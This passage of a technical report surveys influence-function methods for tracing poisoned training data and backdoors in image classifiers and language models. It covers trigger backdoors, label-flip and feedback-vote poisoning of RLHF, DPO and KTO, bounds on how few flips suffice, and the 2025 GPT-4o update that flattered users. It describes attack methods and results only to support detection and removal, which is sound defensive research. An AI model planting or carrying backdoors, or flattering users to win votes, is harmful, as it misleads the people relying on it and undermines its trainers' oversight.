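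| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 0.4% / 47.2% | 0.2% / 48.0% | 2.1% / 62.4% |
| CIFAR-100, BadNet | 3.2% / 70.0% | 1.4% / 100% | 37.3% / 96.9% |

Precision is low even for the best method. To catch all 500 frequency-trigger images in CIFAR-10, EK-FAC flagged about 17,000 of the 50,000 training images and Δ-Influence about 3,800. On Witches' Brew in CIFAR-10, where 1% of the images were poisoned, EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than the 1% precision expected from picking images at random.

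These figures may also overstate how well the methods work. Li and colleagues tuned the thresholds on a validation set where they could measure detection accuracy, and a trainer that doesn't yet know which examples are poisoned can't tune them this way.

Changing the label and editing the image both contribute to detection. On the CIFAR-10 frequency trigger, changing only the label kept recall at 100% but cut precision to 6.3%. Editing only the image gave 28.9% precision but found just 26.4% of the poisoned examples.

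Using more target cases also helps. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, precision against BadNet rose from 49.0% with one target case to 66.7% with five, then barely changed with ten. The insurer can help without seeing any training data by sending the supplier several misclassified letters instead of one.

Li (2025) applied a similar idea to text in *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function*. The method reverses the sentiment of the examples and flags those whose influence is strong and does not change sign. The attack put the name "James Bond" in 1,000 of 50,000 training examples and labelled them positive. Of the 653 examples the method flagged, 23 were poisoned, compared with about 13 expected in a random sample of that size.

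### What retraining can establish

Low precision matters less if removing the flagged examples ends the attack without damaging the model. Li and colleagues counted a removal as successful if the attack success rate fell below 5% after retraining from scratch. Δ-Influence succeeded in all six settings of the table, while the next best methods, EK-FAC and activation clustering, succeeded in three. Activation clustering looks for a separate group among the network's internal responses to each class. Δ-Influence also preserved nearly all of the model's accuracy on ordinary images, since removing a few thousand of the 50,000 training images did little harm.

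The share of the poison that the trainer must find depends on the attack. The frequency trigger kept working unless nearly all the poisoned images were removed. BadNet was easier to defeat, although earlier work that the paper cites found that removing a random half of its poison was not enough.

Against the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found only 19.4% of the poisoned images, yet retraining without the flagged set cut the attack success rate to 0%. Removing the other 80.6% instead left it at 100%. On CIFAR-100, removing the 62.4% that the method found also ended the attack, while removing the remaining 37.6% did not. Li and colleagues conclude that only a few of the poisoned images made the attack succeed.

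That is plausible, but the two removals also differed in how many clean images they included. At 3.3% precision, the CIFAR-10 flagged set contained about 97 poisoned images and some 2,800 clean ones, while the comparison set contained no clean images. Some of those clean images may have helped sustain the misclassification. Removing only the 97 poisoned images would have shown whether removing the clean ones made a difference.

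The same doubt applies more strongly to the sentiment method. Li retrained without the 653 flagged examples and found that the model's rate of positive answers returned to about the level of a model trained on clean data. But 977 of the 1,000 poisoned examples remained in the training set. The 23 that were removed may have been unusually potent, as the paper's term "critical poisons" implies, or the change may have come from removing the 630 clean examples or from variation between training runs. Removing 653 random examples and retraining several times would be a useful control.

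Li also tested the method on a model trained to solve school mathematics problems. The attack made the model answer "James Bond always wins" when the name appeared. Six of the 10 highest-ranked examples and 15 of the top 100 were poisoned. After retraining without those 100, the model stopped producing the phrase and its accuracy did not change. This is a clearer success because the phrase is unlikely to appear by chance. However, most of the poison again seems to have stayed in the data.

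The choice of target case also affects the outcome. Li and colleagues tried starting Δ-Influence from a known poisoned training image instead of the misclassified test image. Against the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, recall fell to 8.4% and the attack still succeeded. On CIFAR-100, the substitute worked. They recommend starting from the misclassified test image, because an individual poisoned image may have little connection with the others.

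Unlearning avoids a full retraining by changing the existing model so that it behaves as if certain examples had never been used. Li and colleagues compared five ways to remove the influence of the flagged images:

- Retraining from scratch removed the attacks and kept accuracy high.
- Continuing to train the existing model without the flagged images, so that their effects fade, worked about as well and took less computation.
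- SCRUB, which pushes up the loss on the flagged images, removed the attacks but lost accuracy.
- SSD, which weakens the weights most tied to the flagged images, also removed the attacks at the expense of accuracy.
- BadT, which trains the model to imitate a deliberately poor one on the flagged images, failed to remove the attacks.

SCRUB and SSD performed poorly because they act directly on the flagged set, which was mostly clean. When Li and colleagues used SCRUB on the larger sets that EK-FAC and activation clustering had flagged, the resulting model was no better than one with random weights. Its attack success rate was low, but so was its accuracy, so a trainer has to measure both.

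*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* compares unlearning with retraining for text summarisation. Its unlearning method raises the model's loss on flagged document-summary pairs in small steps. If the quality of ordinary summaries drops too far, it stops and restores an earlier copy of the model. With 10% of the data poisoned, unlearning removed 85.3% of the bad behaviour on average, and retraining removed all of it. After 14 minutes of influence calculations, unlearning took 14 minutes and retraining took 18. Saving four minutes doesn't seem worth leaving about 15% of the bad behaviour in place. Unlearning would save more time on the paper's bigger models, where each round took about eight minutes and retraining took several hours.

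### Results for plain false labels and for language models

Many of these attacks rely on a trigger, which the alterations can break. False labels without a trigger are closer to what a dishonest rater would produce. *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) tested such labels by changing 20% of the labels of one class, always in the same direction.

Their first dataset was about 11,800 fours and nines from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They relabelled a fifth of the nines as fours, trained a small network, and averaged each training image's influence over all the test images the network misclassified. They kept only the diagonal of the Hessian. One threshold flagged almost 90% of the false labels and only 0.40% of the true ones, a precision of about 96%. Correctly labelled test images made the false labels detectable, even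 though the errors were all of the same kind and could have masked one another.

The second dataset, CheXpert, consists of chest X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues changed the label to "absent" on 20% of the scans that showed fluid around the lungs. They used a network with 11 million weights and computed the Hessian for its last layer only. False labels again tended to score higher, but their scores overlapped heavily with those of true labels. For one misclassified scan, three of the ten most harmful training scans had false labels. Jørgensen and colleagues treat this as better than chance, but if a fifth of all the scans had been mislabelled, a random ten would include three or more about a third of the time. Some of the other high-scoring scans had odd patterns or artefacts, which can make a correctly labelled example harmful too.

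With language models, investigators must also choose what to measure. A classifier's target case has one label, but a chatbot's answer may be a hundred words long with only one of them wrong. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four measures on Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights that they fine-tuned on school science questions: the average loss over the whole response, which is the usual choice; the loss over the explanation alone; the model's raw score (logit) for the answer letter; and the margin between that score and the highest score for any other letter.

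The conditional backdoor taught the model to answer incorrectly when the trigger appeared in one kind of context. Other training examples paired the same trigger with correct answers in a different context, so a search for the trigger alone would also flag correctly labeled examples. The attack succeeded on 80.9% of the prompts it targeted, while accuracy on the control prompts stayed at about 94%.

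The table gives the average precision over the whole ranking. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scored 0.105 here.

| Scoring method | Loss over whole response | Loss over explanation | Answer logit | Answer margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of gradients | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.221 | 0.180 |
| TracIn | 0.481 | 0.104 | 0.872 | 0.782 |
| TRAK | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| LESS, a gradient method for selecting training data | 0.091 | 0.088 | 0.183 | 0.207 |

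When TracIn used the answer logit, 94.7% of the examples in the top 5% of its ranking were poisoned. It flagged only 0.1% of the innocent examples that contained the trigger, compared with 2.9% when it used the loss over the whole response. Removing the top 10% of the ranking and retraining cut the attack success rate to about 5%, with little change in accuracy on clean questions. TracIn outperformed the other methods, which suggests that saved checkpoints can be worth keeping, although those methods may have performed worse for other reasons.

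The whole-response loss probably did badly because it averages over many words. If a response has 50 word-pieces, the wrong answer letter contributes only a fiftieth of the average, and the gradients from the explanation can outweigh it. When the researchers corrupted the explanations instead, the order reversed, and the product of gradients scored 0.596 with the explanation loss and 0.242 with the answer margin. The trainer should therefore score whichever part of the response users complain about, the answer or the reasoning.

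No measure was best for every method. On CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the labels randomly changed, replacing loss with the logit raised TracIn's average precision from 0.349 to 0.602 but lowered LiSSA's from 0.535 to 0.421. Li, Zhao and colleagues advise trying several measures and testing the flagged examples by removing them.

Poison in summaries is harder to trace to a single word, because a summary can be fluent and still be slanted or contain one wrong fact. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* covers four such attacks, which reversed the sentiment, inserted toxic text, changed a fact or added demographic bias. With 10% of the examples poisoned, the top fifth of the influence ranking contained 71% to 86% of the poisoned examples, depending on the model and the attack. Even at 86%, more than half of that top fifth was clean. A second stage therefore checked each candidate for signs of these attacks,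 for example by comparing the summary's sentiment with the document's. This raised precision to 86% to 96%.

The reported recall of 84% to 94% probably covers only the poison that reached the second stage, where examples are filtered. For one model and attack, the top-scoring fifth of examples held 86% of the poison, yet the reported recall after filtering was 93%. Filtering can only discard examples, so recall over all the poison can't exceed 86%. If the 93% applies only to the poison in that top fifth, overall recall would be about 80%.

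The second stage also depends on knowing what kind of damage to look for. It would catch a hostile summary of a friendly article, but it has no check for a claims letter wrongly marked "routine". An attacker who knows about the ranking can also try to keep poisoned labels out of the top ranks. When the poison was spread evenly across high, medium and low influence, recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%.

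### Clean examples that make the poison work

Apart from the subset models, the methods so far score each example against a fixed set of other data. But an example's effect can depend heavily on that other data. In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found that some poisoned examples do little until someone adds clean ones.

One experiment used 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each marked with a white patch and labelled as a seven. A small network was fine-tuned on these together with correctly labelled fives, sixes, eights and nines. When the patch was added to test images of those last four digits, the network classified 9.8% of them as sevens. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4, without the patch, to the training data raised that rate to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 other correctly labelled digits instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the increase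 wasn't caused simply by the amount of clean data.

The likely reason is that the poisoned images alone are ambiguous. The network can fit them by learning that digits from 0 to 4 now count as sevens, without learning much about the patch. The clean digits rule this out, leaving the patch as the only explanation. The effect can be larger in language models. Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on 5,000 poisoned number lists alone never answered in German when the user's name was Michael, which was the hidden behaviour. With 100,000 clean lists added, it did so 72.0% of the time.

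Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model in which the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n_c$ the number of clean ones. The number $q$, also from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones apart from the trigger. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists attributing the poisoned labels to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean examples.

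The formula also shows which kind of example would have more influence. Differentiating it gives the effect of one more clean example relative to one more poisoned example:

$$\frac{\partial L/\partial n_c}{\partial L/\partial n_p}=\frac{q\,n_p^2}{(a+q\,n_c)^2}$$

With 5,000 poisoned examples and 1,000 matching clean ones, each clean example adds about 23 times as much to the backdoor as each poisoned one. With 100,000 clean ones, each poisoned example adds about 400 times as much as each clean one. Clean data far outnumber the poison in most attacks, so the poisoned examples should still rank highest. But matching clean examples can be scarce. If the insurer's supplier had only a few correctly labelled letters that resembled the poisoned ones, those letters might rank highest, and a reviewer would find nothing wrong with them.

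Clarke and colleagues did not compute influence scores, so this is an inference from their regression model. If it holds, removing mostly clean examples could end an attack while leaving the poison in the data, and the next batch of clean examples could bring the attack back. This might explain some of the successful removals with very low precision. A trainer also couldn't show that a suspicious batch is safe by training on it alone, because it may be dangerous only in combination with clean examples.

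### From a ranking to a tested removal

The supplier of the insurer's model could turn these results into a procedure with five steps.

1. **Flag.** Collect several target cases and set some aside for the final test. Score the training letters against the rest, and repeat the scoring with altered versions of each target case, for example with the firm's name removed or the label changed. If the supplier knows who labelled each letter, it should also add up the scores by rater.
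2. **Inspect.** Have people read the flagged letters without telling them which label the supplier suspects. At 13% precision, a reviewer would read seven or eight letters to find one that was poisoned. Correctly labelled letters near the top also deserve a note, because they may be supplying the contrast that makes the trigger work.
3. **Remove.** Take the confirmed false labels out of the training set, but keep a copy with the scores and label sources as evidence. Correcting a label is an alternative if the letter itself is genuine. If inspection can't separate good from bad, the supplier can remove the whole flagged set, and then test later whether the poison is still there.
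4. **Retrain.** Use the original settings, and train more than once with different random starts. As a control, retrain after removing the same number of randomly chosen letters. A second control should remove only the confirmed false labels, to find out whether they were responsible.
5. **Measure again.** Test the retrained models on the target cases set aside earlier and on new letters that name the repair firm. Compare the attack success rate with that of the controls, and check accuracy on ordinary letters.

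Reviewers' time is likely to be the main limit on the second step. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (*Follow the Gradient*, 2026) computed compressed gradients for 939,343 training examples in about an hour on eight processors. They were searching for data that seems harmless but weakens a model's safety training, not for falsified labels, and they removed the top 20% of the ranking, or nearly 188,000 examples. That is far too many for people to read, so a trainer working at that scale would have to rely on retraining to judge the effect of removing them.

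If the attack still works after retraining, the supplier can lower the threshold, score the remaining letters against the retrained model and repeat the process. The letters need new scores because removing some examples changes how much the others influence the model. If the attack still works after several rounds, the false labels may be outside the scored letters, in the data used to train an older model that the supplier had fine-tuned.

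## Tracing poisoned preference labels from raters and users

Preference labels are harder to check than the labels on claims letters. A reviewer who reads a letter about failed brakes can confirm that it is urgent, but a preference label records only that someone liked one response more than another. Suppose the insurer also runs a customer chatbot on a model trained by a large provider that runs a public chat service, and the chatbot keeps recommending the same repair firm. The cause could be a few hundred votes that strangers cast on that service months earlier.

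### How a vote changes the model

Many developers first train a reward model, a separate network that gives each response a score. It learns from prompts with two responses each and a label for the one the rater preferred. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons, the probability that a rater prefers response $a$ to response $b$ is

$$\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

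where $r$ is the score. Call the preferred response's score minus the other one's the margin, $m$. The loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, so training widens the margins. A margin of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5 and a margin of 2 to 0.88. The developer then has the language model write responses, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

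Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs. It uses the same loss, but with the score

$$r(a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the current model gives response $a$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ is that probability before this stage of training, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The margin measures how much this stage has increased the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the other.

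Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) works with single responses, which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Hillel and colleagues give its loss as

$$1-\sigma\big(f\beta\,[\log\tfrac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}-z_0]\big)$$

where $f$ is 1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down, and $z_0$ measures how far the model has drifted overall from its starting point on that prompt. An upvote makes the response more likely and a downvote makes it less likely.

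With all three methods, the provider keeps the labels in its files and deploys only the changed weights. The insurer's customers get responses from those weights but don't see the votes or the conversations in which people cast them.

### Poisoning through the feedback button

Hillel and colleagues tested whether someone who can only write prompts and vote on responses could plant a false claim in a model. Because the attacker can't write the responses, they have to get the model to produce the false claim some of the time and then vote for it. The main experiments used KTO to train an open model with seven billion parameters on 2,000 examples. Of these, 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback.

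One false claim described an invented animal as real. The model chose this claim over the correct answer 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. When the researchers instead wrote the poisoned training examples themselves, the model chose it 97% of the time. Scores on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed.

In the fake-news test, a model trained on 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones chose the false headline 73% of the time. The baseline was 34%, because small models often guess at financial questions. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. They suggest that ordinary feedback mostly moves the weights in unrelated directions, so it does little to cancel the effect of the poisoned examples.

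The effects were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 training examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned, it went back to its old answers about the animal and the news. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. The exception was insecure code, where 200 poisoned examples were enough to put the security flaw in 60% of the model's open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to shift a model between behaviours it already has than to teach it a new fact. If so, the insurer has reason to worry, since a chatbot can already name several repair firms and the attacker only has to change which one it favours.

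Switching from KTO to DPO on the same data cut the rate to 11% on the two-option questions and 5% in open-ended answers. The paper calls these effects comparable to KTO's, but 11% is far below 51%. The experiments assume that the provider trains on all the attacker's votes, but a provider that caps each account's contributions might not.

### Why a fitted label is hard to find

For a pairwise loss, the gradient of a training example is

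$$\nabla L=-\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\nabla m$$

The last factor is the direction that widens the margin. The factor in front is a weight equal to one minus the probability the model assigns to the label, as in logistic regression.

Suppose a reward model has learned from honest raters that a balanced answer about repair firms beats a promotional one by a margin of 2. A correct label on this pair has a weight of 0.12. If an attacker flips the label, the margin under that label is −2 and the weight is 0.88. The false label shifts the model in the opposite direction with more than seven times the weight, so there is a good chance of finding it with an influence ranking.

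As training continues, the model may start to fit the flipped label. Once the promotional answer leads by a margin of 1, the label's weight has fallen to 0.27, the same as for a correct label with that margin.

| Label and stage of training | Margin under that label | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 2 | 0.12 |
| Flipped label, before the model fits it | −2 | 0.88 |
| Flipped label, partly fitted | 1 | 0.27 |
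| Flipped label, closely fitted | 3 | 0.05 |
| Any label at the start of DPO | 0 | 0.50 |

The last row shows a limit on how much an early checkpoint can help. DPO starts from the reference model, so at first every margin is zero and every label has the same weight. The most useful checkpoint probably comes later, when the model has learned what most raters prefer but hasn't yet memorised the exceptions.

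With KTO, a false vote doesn't stand out by its weight at any stage. If $u$ is the quantity inside $\sigma$ and $z_0$ is held fixed, the weight is $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, which is the same for $u$ and $-u$. A thumbs up at $u=2$ and a thumbs down on the same response both have a weight of 0.10, and their gradients differ only in direction.

For pairwise losses, an investigator can avoid part of the problem by estimating the effect of correcting a label instead of removing it. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) proved in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that flipping a label shifts the DPO gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the model's current parameters. In the example, the weights of the two possible labels are 0.12 and 0.88 at first, and 0.27 and 0.73 after the model partly fits the flipped label. Both pairs add up to 1, so a correction keeps its full strength in the calculation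 even when the model has fitted the label closely.

True labels also keep their full strength, so the ranking depends only on whether reversing a label would improve the answer on the target case. The proof covers log-linear models, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. In a full neural network, the two weights still add up to 1, but the direction $\nabla m$ changes during training.

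### How few flips are enough

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, flipped labels to make a reward model score chosen outcomes higher or lower. Flipping 0.3% of the labels in a language model's safety training succeeded nearly every time. In many other tests, which covered simulated robots, video games and product recommendations, the best attack needed 1% to 10%. None of the existing defences they tried worked consistently, and the attack on safety training remained nearly 100% effective against them.

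One attack flips the labels on the pairs most similar to the outcome the attacker cares about, and it often matched more elaborate methods. This may make tracing easier, since labels chosen this way would be close to the target case and probably have related gradients.

Yang, Xu and Lai calculated how many flips an attacker needs at a minimum. In their log-linear setting, one flip can shift the gradient by at most $2\beta$. To make training end at the attacker's chosen model, the shifts must cancel $g$, the gradient of the loss on the clean data at that model. The number of flips $K$ must therefore satisfy

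$$K\ge\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{2\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1 and $g$ has length 20, the attacker needs at least 100 flips, and that many suffice only if all the shifts have full strength and point the same way. A second result allows for shifts in different directions. If no flip shifts the gradient by more than $B$, and no two shifts have a cosine similarity above $\mu$ in size, then $K$ flips can't reach the target exactly when

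$$\lVert g\rVert> B\sqrt{K+\mu K(K-1)}$$

With $B=1$ and 100 flips, the right-hand side is 10 for unrelated shifts, 33 for a similarity of 0.1 and 100 for identical shifts. A provider that holds the pairs could use this to show that an attacker with a limited number of votes could not have achieved a particular target. Failing the test doesn't mean that an attack exists.

The theory may also explain why 10,000 clean examples had so little effect in the fake-news test. The loss is a sum over all pairs, so doubling the honest comparisons about repair firms would roughly double $g$ and the number of flips needed, but honest comparisons about cooking would probably add very little to $g$ in the directions that matter.

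An attacker can also flip fewer labels by choosing them well. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* shows that different sets of label changes can produce the same reward model when the pairs greatly outnumber the model's features. The researchers started with an attack that flipped 5% of the labels to make answers longer, then looked for a smaller set of flips. This reduced the number of flips by 20% to 30% on a dataset of 160,800 pairs and by 8% to 13% on one of about 74,000, but made no difference on one of 3,820. On the largest dataset, the attacker still had to flip more than 5,000 labels, and the answers lengthened less than under the original attack. The calculations also assume that the attacker can see the whole labelled dataset, which a single rater normally couldn't.

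This result also affects investigators. If two different sets of false labels lead to the same reward model, an investigator cannot work out which set the attacker used from the model alone and needs the labels themselves.

A provider could try to protect its next model without finding the culprits. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), Yang, Xu and Lai remove the pairs whose labels would shift the gradient most if flipped. The size of that shift is the same for a true label and a flipped one, so the method doesn't identify which labels are poisoned. With 30% of 160,000 labels flipped, it reduced a measure of distance to the clean model from 0.155 to 0.018, but the attacker in that test had flipped exactly the kind of pairs the method removes. Against an attack aimed at a chosen target model, adding the removal step to a stabilised form of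 DPO reduced the distance by only 9%.

### Two tests of influence scores on preference data

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, planted biased labels in a public dataset of conversations and tried to find them. They flipped 6.56% of the labels on 15,000 pairs to favour the longer response. In a second experiment, they flipped 4.17% to favour the more flattering one. They trained reward models with eight billion weights on these data and scored each training pair with a faster version of DataInf. As targets, they used sets of honest comparisons that ran against the bias, rather than a single case. One set contained 2,629 pairs in which raters had preferred the shorter response.

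Influence scores ranked a randomly chosen flipped label above a randomly chosen unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery. Guessing would give 50%. The other scoring methods, which used the model's confidence or the distance from the honest comparisons, reached at most about 62%. Influence scores also beat two commercial language models asked to judge which response was more helpful. For flattery, the scores detected 14.8% more of the flipped labels than GPT-4o did at the same false alarm rate.

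However, precision was low. To find 80% of the length-biased labels, the detector also had to flag 33.6% of the others. That is about 5,500 flagged pairs, 14% of which had labels the researchers had flipped. For flattery, the same recall required flagging more than half the dataset, at 6% precision.

These figures count every unflipped label as correct, although the original raters also made mistakes. Min and colleagues therefore ran the method on the unaltered dataset as well and asked people to check the 100 pairs that looked most harmful. The checkers judged 47 of them to be mislabelled, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. This is probably the most useful result for a provider, because nobody had planted these errors.

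The retraining results are harder to interpret. Min and colleagues reversed the same number of labels as they had originally flipped, choosing those with the most harmful scores, and trained again. Accuracy on the comparisons where the shorter response was better rose from 49.9% to 59.4%, slightly above the 58.5% from the clean data. But the scores had been computed to improve results on those same comparisons, and accuracy where the longer response was better fell from 44.9% to 40.8%. Weighted by group size, overall accuracy was about 47% before the correction and 49% after it. Random guessing would score about 50%, so either these reward models were poor or the published figures contain a mistake.

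In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) tested removal instead of detection. They used about 8,500 pairs from TL;DR, a dataset in which crowd workers chose the better of two summaries. To save computation, they kept mainly short summaries and discarded the texts being summarised. They trained a reward model with one billion weights and used conjugate gradient to compute influence scores against 100 validation pairs. They then retrained the model without the examples that looked most harmful.

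Removing 10% of the examples gave the largest gain in accuracy, 1.5% over training on all of them. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias report that this gain was not statistically significant. With 1,000 test pairs, the margin of error is about three percentage points. At this level, choosing which examples to remove by influence score worked better than choosing at random or by plain gradient products, which omit the Hessian. The plain products were about as bad as random choice at finding harmful examples, but better than influence scores at finding helpful ones. An investigator looking for poison would therefore have some reason to keep the Hessian.

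Neither test involved an adversary. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias worked with the ordinary mistakes and disagreements of crowd workers, so they had no list of false labels to calculate precision or recall from. Min and colleagues simulated a bias in their main experiment and studied honest errors in the follow-up. Hillel and colleagues and Wu and colleagues did simulate an adversary, but neither team tried to trace the labels with influence scores in its experiments.

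An adversary could make the search harder by using fewer labels. If 45 of 15,000 labels (0.3%) were false, a detector as good as the one for length bias would find 36 of them and flag about 5,000 others. An adversary could also choose a bias that the investigator doesn't expect. Min and colleagues knew which bias they were looking for when they chose the honest comparisons, and performance dropped sharply when they took the comparisons from a different dataset. The insurer's case is easier in this respect because the chatbot's answers already name the firm. A narrow set of comparisons about that firm might separate the false labels better than a broad set about length.

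A high influence score can also reflect a rater's honest priorities. In another simulation by Min and colleagues, an expert and a less skilled labeller weighted qualities such as correctness and brevity differently, and disagreed on about 27% of pairs. Influence scores helped move the less skilled labeller's priorities toward the expert's.

### A sincere signal that went wrong

User feedback can contribute to a harmful change in a model even without an attacker. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that the update's changes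 together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the votes probably amplified the shift.

Besides adding the votes, the update changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, and OpenAI calls its account an early assessment, so the episode doesn't show how much effect the votes would have had by themselves.

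OpenAI released the update even though a few expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new model. That trial used thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as one of its measures, so a model that had learned to win votes would tend to do well on it.

An influence trace from a flattering answer would presumably have led to a very large number of votes from people who really did like such answers, so a reviewer couldn't call those labels false. The problem was how much weight OpenAI gave them, which is recorded in the training settings and not in the individual labels. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it was changing how it collects feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

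### What the provider can trace and the user cannot

Suppose the insurer reports the repair-firm recommendations to the provider. For each complaint, the provider has to pair the promotional answer with a balanced one, then check which the reward model scores higher. If the balanced answer scores higher, the preference labels behind that reward model are probably not the main cause, and the provider should look at its other reward signals and training data. If the promotional answer scores higher, the provider can use the pair as the target case and score the labels. With DPO, it can run the same check on the language model directly.

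A useful log would record each vote along with the prompt, both responses, the time, the account or rater, the version of the model that wrote the responses, and the training runs that used the vote. The provider could then add up the influence scores by account and retrain the reward model without a suspicious account's votes.

Compression can make the gradients practical to store. Min and colleagues reduced each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes with little loss of accuracy. For 100,000 pairs, that reduces the total from 16 terabytes to about 26 gigabytes. At that scale, compression took 11 hours, and computing the scores afterwards took about a minute and a half.

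An account is not necessarily a person, though. Wu and colleagues point out that attackers can open fake accounts, take over real ones or pay hired raters, and that people often give feedback anonymously online. The provider may find 200 suspicious votes spread over 50 accounts with no record of who controlled them. Fans of the repair firm might have voted for it sincerely. Similar timing or nearly identical prompts would be better evidence of coordination than the scores.

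The insurer can't do any of this. It knows at most its own conversations and votes, and not whether the provider used them for training. It can't see how many other people voted on answers about the firm, or whether votes influenced the recommendations, which could also come from web pages in the original training text. But it can collect more examples. In the length-bias experiment, 50 honest comparisons were enough to detect the biased labels, and the insurer's claims staff could write 50 balanced answers about repair firms in a day or two.

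## Using only the final model, or a substitute for it

Suppose the supplier of the claims model gives the insurer all the training letters, with their labels, and the model's final weights. The supplier has deleted the checkpoints and refuses to share its training program. The insurer can compute gradients for every letter, but it can't rerun the training to find out how the model would have turned out without a particular letter.

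Wei and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An investigator with the training algorithm can retrain the model on different parts of the data. One with checkpoints and learning rates can follow an example's effect through training, as TracIn does. One with only the final model can do neither. Outsiders have the final model at most. Trainers usually have the algorithm or the checkpoints, but they may also have to work from the final model if retraining would take too much computation. At all three levels, Wei and colleagues assume the investigator has the full training set.

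### Measuring sensitivity by further training

Retraining without a letter measures how much that letter contributed to the model. Wei and colleagues doubt that anyone can recover this contribution from the final weights, because the investigator can't remove the letter from the original run. They propose measuring sensitivity instead, meaning how differently the finished model would develop if training continued without the letter.

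A label's contribution to the final model can differ from the effect of continuing training without it. For example, a false label may have introduced an error early on that hundreds of later letters reinforced. That label contributed a lot, but continuing training without it might change almost nothing.

To measure sensitivity, the investigator starts from the final weights and trains for a while on the full dataset $D$. They then return to the same starting weights and train for the same time without the example $z$. If $\theta_D$ and $\theta_{D\setminus z}$ are the weights after these two runs, the score is

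$$a(z)=\mathbb{E}\big[L(z_{\text{target}},\theta_{D\setminus z})-L(z_{\text{target}},\theta_D)\big]$$

As before, a negative score means that leaving out $z$ lowers the loss on the target case.

The second term adjusts for the effect of further training itself. Most trainers stop before the loss reaches a minimum, so more training changes the model even when no letter is left out. Suppose the loss on the brake letter falls from 3.0 to 2.6 after further training on everything, and from 3.0 to 2.5 after further training without one letter. The omitted letter's score is 2.5 − 2.6 = −0.1, although the loss fell by 0.5.

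The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over random orders of the training examples. Changing the order can change the model more than removing one letter does, so a single pair of runs is unreliable. Wei and colleagues averaged over 100 orders, but 10 or 20 gave most of the benefit.

On some datasets, the adjustment left a bias that varied during training, so for their main results they subtracted the average loss over all the runs that each left out one example. This doesn't change the ranking, but the sign then shows only whether an example did more or less harm than the average example tested.

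Further training takes too much computation to test every letter. In their text experiment, Wei and colleagues left out each of 50 examples in turn and repeated the training with 100 different orders of the data. Each run took 12 minutes, for a total of about 1,000 hours on a graphics processor. At that speed, testing 50,000 letters with 20 orders each would take 200,000 hours. The insurer could test a shortlist this way, but it would need a faster method to choose it.

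### How closely the faster methods match

Wei and colleagues compared further training with eight faster methods on four tabular datasets, one image dataset and one dataset of short texts. They compared the methods' scores using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional and about 0 when they are unrelated.

On the tabular data, first-order methods, which multiply gradients and leave out the Hessian, matched further training well at first but less well as it continued. The match for conjugate gradient and LiSSA held steady or improved, but never reached the first-order methods' early peak. DataInf behaved like a first-order method despite its correction for curvature, and its scores were nearly proportional to plain gradient products.

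A short calculation suggests why. Near a minimum, leaving out one example shifts the weights along a direction with curvature $h$ by

$$\frac{1-(1-\eta h)^t}{h}\,g$$

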